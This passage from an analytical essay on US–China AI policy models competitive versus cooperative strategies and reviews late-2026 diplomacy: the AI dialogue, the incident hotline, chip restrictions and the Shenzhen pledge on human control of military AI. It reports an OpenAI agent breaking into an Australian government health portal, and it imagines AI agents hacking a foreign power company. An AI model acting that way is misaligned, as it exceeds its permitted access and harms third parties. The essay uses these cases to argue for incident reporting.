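Let p be the probability that a lead is decisive. The competitive package is then worth 6p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 4p, and the cooperative package is worth 2p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 6p. The good mix is worth 5 whatever the value of p. It beats cooperation when p is above 0.5 and competition when p is below 0.75, so it is the best choice between those two values.

The poor mix is never the best choice. The two pure packages are each worth 4.4 when p = 0.6, and at any other value of p one of them is worth more. A mix that scores the same in both worlds is therefore worth choosing only if it scores above 4.4, which depends on how compatible its policies are. A government that protects its model weights while letting inspectors count its chips might get most of the benefit of each policy. One that threatens to bomb data centres while asking for access to them might neither gain access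 nor make a credible threat.

The 6 for competition is the most controversial number in the table. Katzke and Futerman would put it far lower, since they expect most such races to end badly. If the 6 becomes a 1, competition is worth 2 − p, and cooperation beats it at every value of p, even when a lead is certain to be decisive. The good mix's score of 5 would almost certainly fall too, because it was based on the assumption that competing was worth something.

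Policy also changes the probability. A race would speed up AI research, which could make a decisive lead more likely. Suppose p is 70 per cent if the government competes and 40 per cent if it cooperates. Competition is worth 2 + 4 × 0.7 = 4.8, and cooperation is worth 8 − 6 × 0.4 = 5.6, which also beats the good mix. But an analyst who treated the 70 per cent as fixed would value cooperation at only 8 − 6 × 0.7 = 3.8 and recommend a race.

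The order of the steps also matters, because a government can't take back secrets it has disclosed. Suppose p is 50 per cent and the government will find out in two years which world it is in. If it cooperates first and publishes its methods, it still scores 8 if no lead is decisive, but if a lead is decisive, it switches too late and scores 3 instead of 6, for an average of 5.5. If it competes first, it scores 6 if a lead is decisive and x if it has to switch to cooperation, for an average of (6 + x)/2. Competing first is better if x is above 5, that is, if the government could still repair most of the damage to trust.

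Someone who expects a race to ruin relations for a decade would put x well below 5. A race can also have effects that are much harder to undo than a leak, such as war. Secrets also lose value with time. If China would discover a method by itself in seven months, publishing it now would deprive the United States of at most seven months of exclusive use. A cautious government could therefore begin by disclosing less sensitive information, such as chip counts and year-old methods, and keep its newest methods secret until it knew more.

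### The United States and China since September 2026

American policy towards China in the autumn of 2026 combined cooperation and competition, sometimes within the same week.

| Date | Step | Package |
|---|---|---|
| 24–25 September | Trump and Xi agree on an AI dialogue and an incident channel | Cooperative |
| 30 September | The Pentagon announces a command for autonomous warfare | Competitive |
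| 16 November | Washington restricts Chinese use of American chips abroad | Competitive |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi discuss human control of AI in Shenzhen | Cooperative |
| 20 November | Trump promises "joint guardrails" and repeats that whoever wins the race wins | Both |

*世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (陈, 2026), a report from China's state broadcaster, traces the talks to a 2023 summit in San Francisco. Officials first met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in principle to new talks.

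After the September summit, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange to take place by November. The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name is less ambitious than it sounds.

It is unclear whether officials held that exchange. In a speech reported on 11 November, Bessent said the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two countries to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he also said the two sides would take the dialogue further in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) mentions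 no separate session on AI. By contrast, China's commerce ministry announced that a new Board of Trade had met by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The leaders' conversation may have been the promised exchange, or officials may have met without publicity.

In early October Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, said he understood that the incident channel between the U.S. and China was already working. A month later, Bessent said the two countries were still setting it up. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government had said which incidents would count or what each would tell the other.

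The technology analyst Paul Triolo told the American broadcaster VOA that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which incidents are serious enough to tell each other about. He suggests that one such incident could be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

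A recent case shows why reporting by companies has to come first. In June an OpenAI agent collecting medical data broke into an Australian government health portal. According to 陈, OpenAI noticed only in August and told Australia on 10 September. If the portal had been Chinese, even a perfect hotline between Washington and Beijing would not have helped for the first two months, because the American government would have had nothing to report.

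**The Shenzhen understanding.** On 20 November, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This covers much more than the 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons, but there is less evidence for it. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes it. In the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says only that AI must always remain under human control. The leaders did reaffirm in writing that day, in a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

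The phrase "human involvement" could also mean several things. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to approve each attack or only the whole operation. Suppose an AI system picks 500 targets for a drone campaign. If only the operation needs approval, one signature might be enough. If each attack needs approval, an officer who spent a minute on each target would need over eight hours, and a military in a hurry would be tempted to cut the review to a few seconds per target. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so that they can decide faster than their opponents.

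Human review is still worth having. CNN reported in September that an American military AI system had wrongly identified a merchant ship as carrying nuclear material. Forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer prevented the mistake by rechecking the intelligence. The officer found that an analyst had produced it with a chatbot and passed it on.

The restrictions of 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, were meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in data centres outside China. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump suggested that Chinese companies might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once those chips are no longer the most advanced.

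That offer depends on the date, not on anything China does. If Washington had offered to relax the restrictions once China declared its large data centres, the restrictions would have served as the competitive half of a dual-track policy. As they stand, they may slow Chinese companies a little, but they give Beijing no reason to accept limits. Trump also said he wouldn't allow American companies to build data centres abroad, which would rule out placing American chips in other countries as collateral for a promise to China.

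On his return from Asia, Trump said that AI might be "too super" and that he and Xi would adopt joint guardrails. At the same press conference, he said "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Bessent sees no contradiction, because he considers staying ahead and keeping humans in charge of major operations two very different matters. He is clearly describing competition in some areas and cooperation in others.

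Military planning leaves rather little room for cooperation between the United States and China. US Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth adopted an "AI-first" strategy for the armed forces early in 2026, and in September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand their use of AI and drones. China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Neither government has said it would give up any military system because of the Shenzhen understanding.

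### What the talks amount to

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classifies the September agreements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that rivals take to be more transparent and communicate better with each other. Such measures are meant to lower tension and the risk that an accident or a misunderstanding leads to war. She points out that the agreements aren't arms control, since they don't limit either country's AI, change the balance of power, or provide for verification or enforcement.

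By that standard, the incident channel could be quite valuable. If a swarm of American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials would have to decide within hours whether it was an attack. American officials might prevent retaliation by calling to explain that a company had lost control of its agents and giving technical details that Chinese engineers could check. The call would require much less trust than a treaty, since both sides want to avoid an unintended war.

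But the hotline is weak evidence of whether either country would restrain its AI development. Suppose China thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the United States would honour a limit on training. An American government would fear accidents either way, so China expects it to set up a hotline with 95 per cent probability if it would honour the limit and 80 per cent if it plans to race. The hotline then raises China's estimate only to 0.475/0.875 ≈ 54 per cent.

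The Shenzhen understanding is weaker still as a confidence-building measure, because a rival can't tell from outside whether a person or a machine approved an attack. The two governments could make it more useful by agreeing on what counts as a major operation and having officers from each side explain their approval procedures. Exchanging testing methods would be more useful than either country's promises, because both would have better tests even if relations broke down.

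Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be about as much as the relationship allows. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, so neither side wants to give much away. This seems right for 2026, although small agreements can make larger ones easier. Officials who have exchanged test results for a year will know whom to call and which questions the other side refuses to answer.

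The arrangement also depends heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and analysts told CNA that he now has less room to deliver what he promises. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and the analysts said Beijing is ready to answer further American restrictions in kind. If that dispute also ended the AI talks, the two countries would lose the incident channel when they were most likely to misread each other. They could reduce that risk by giving the channel to permanent technical staff and agreeing in writing to keep it open during disputes.
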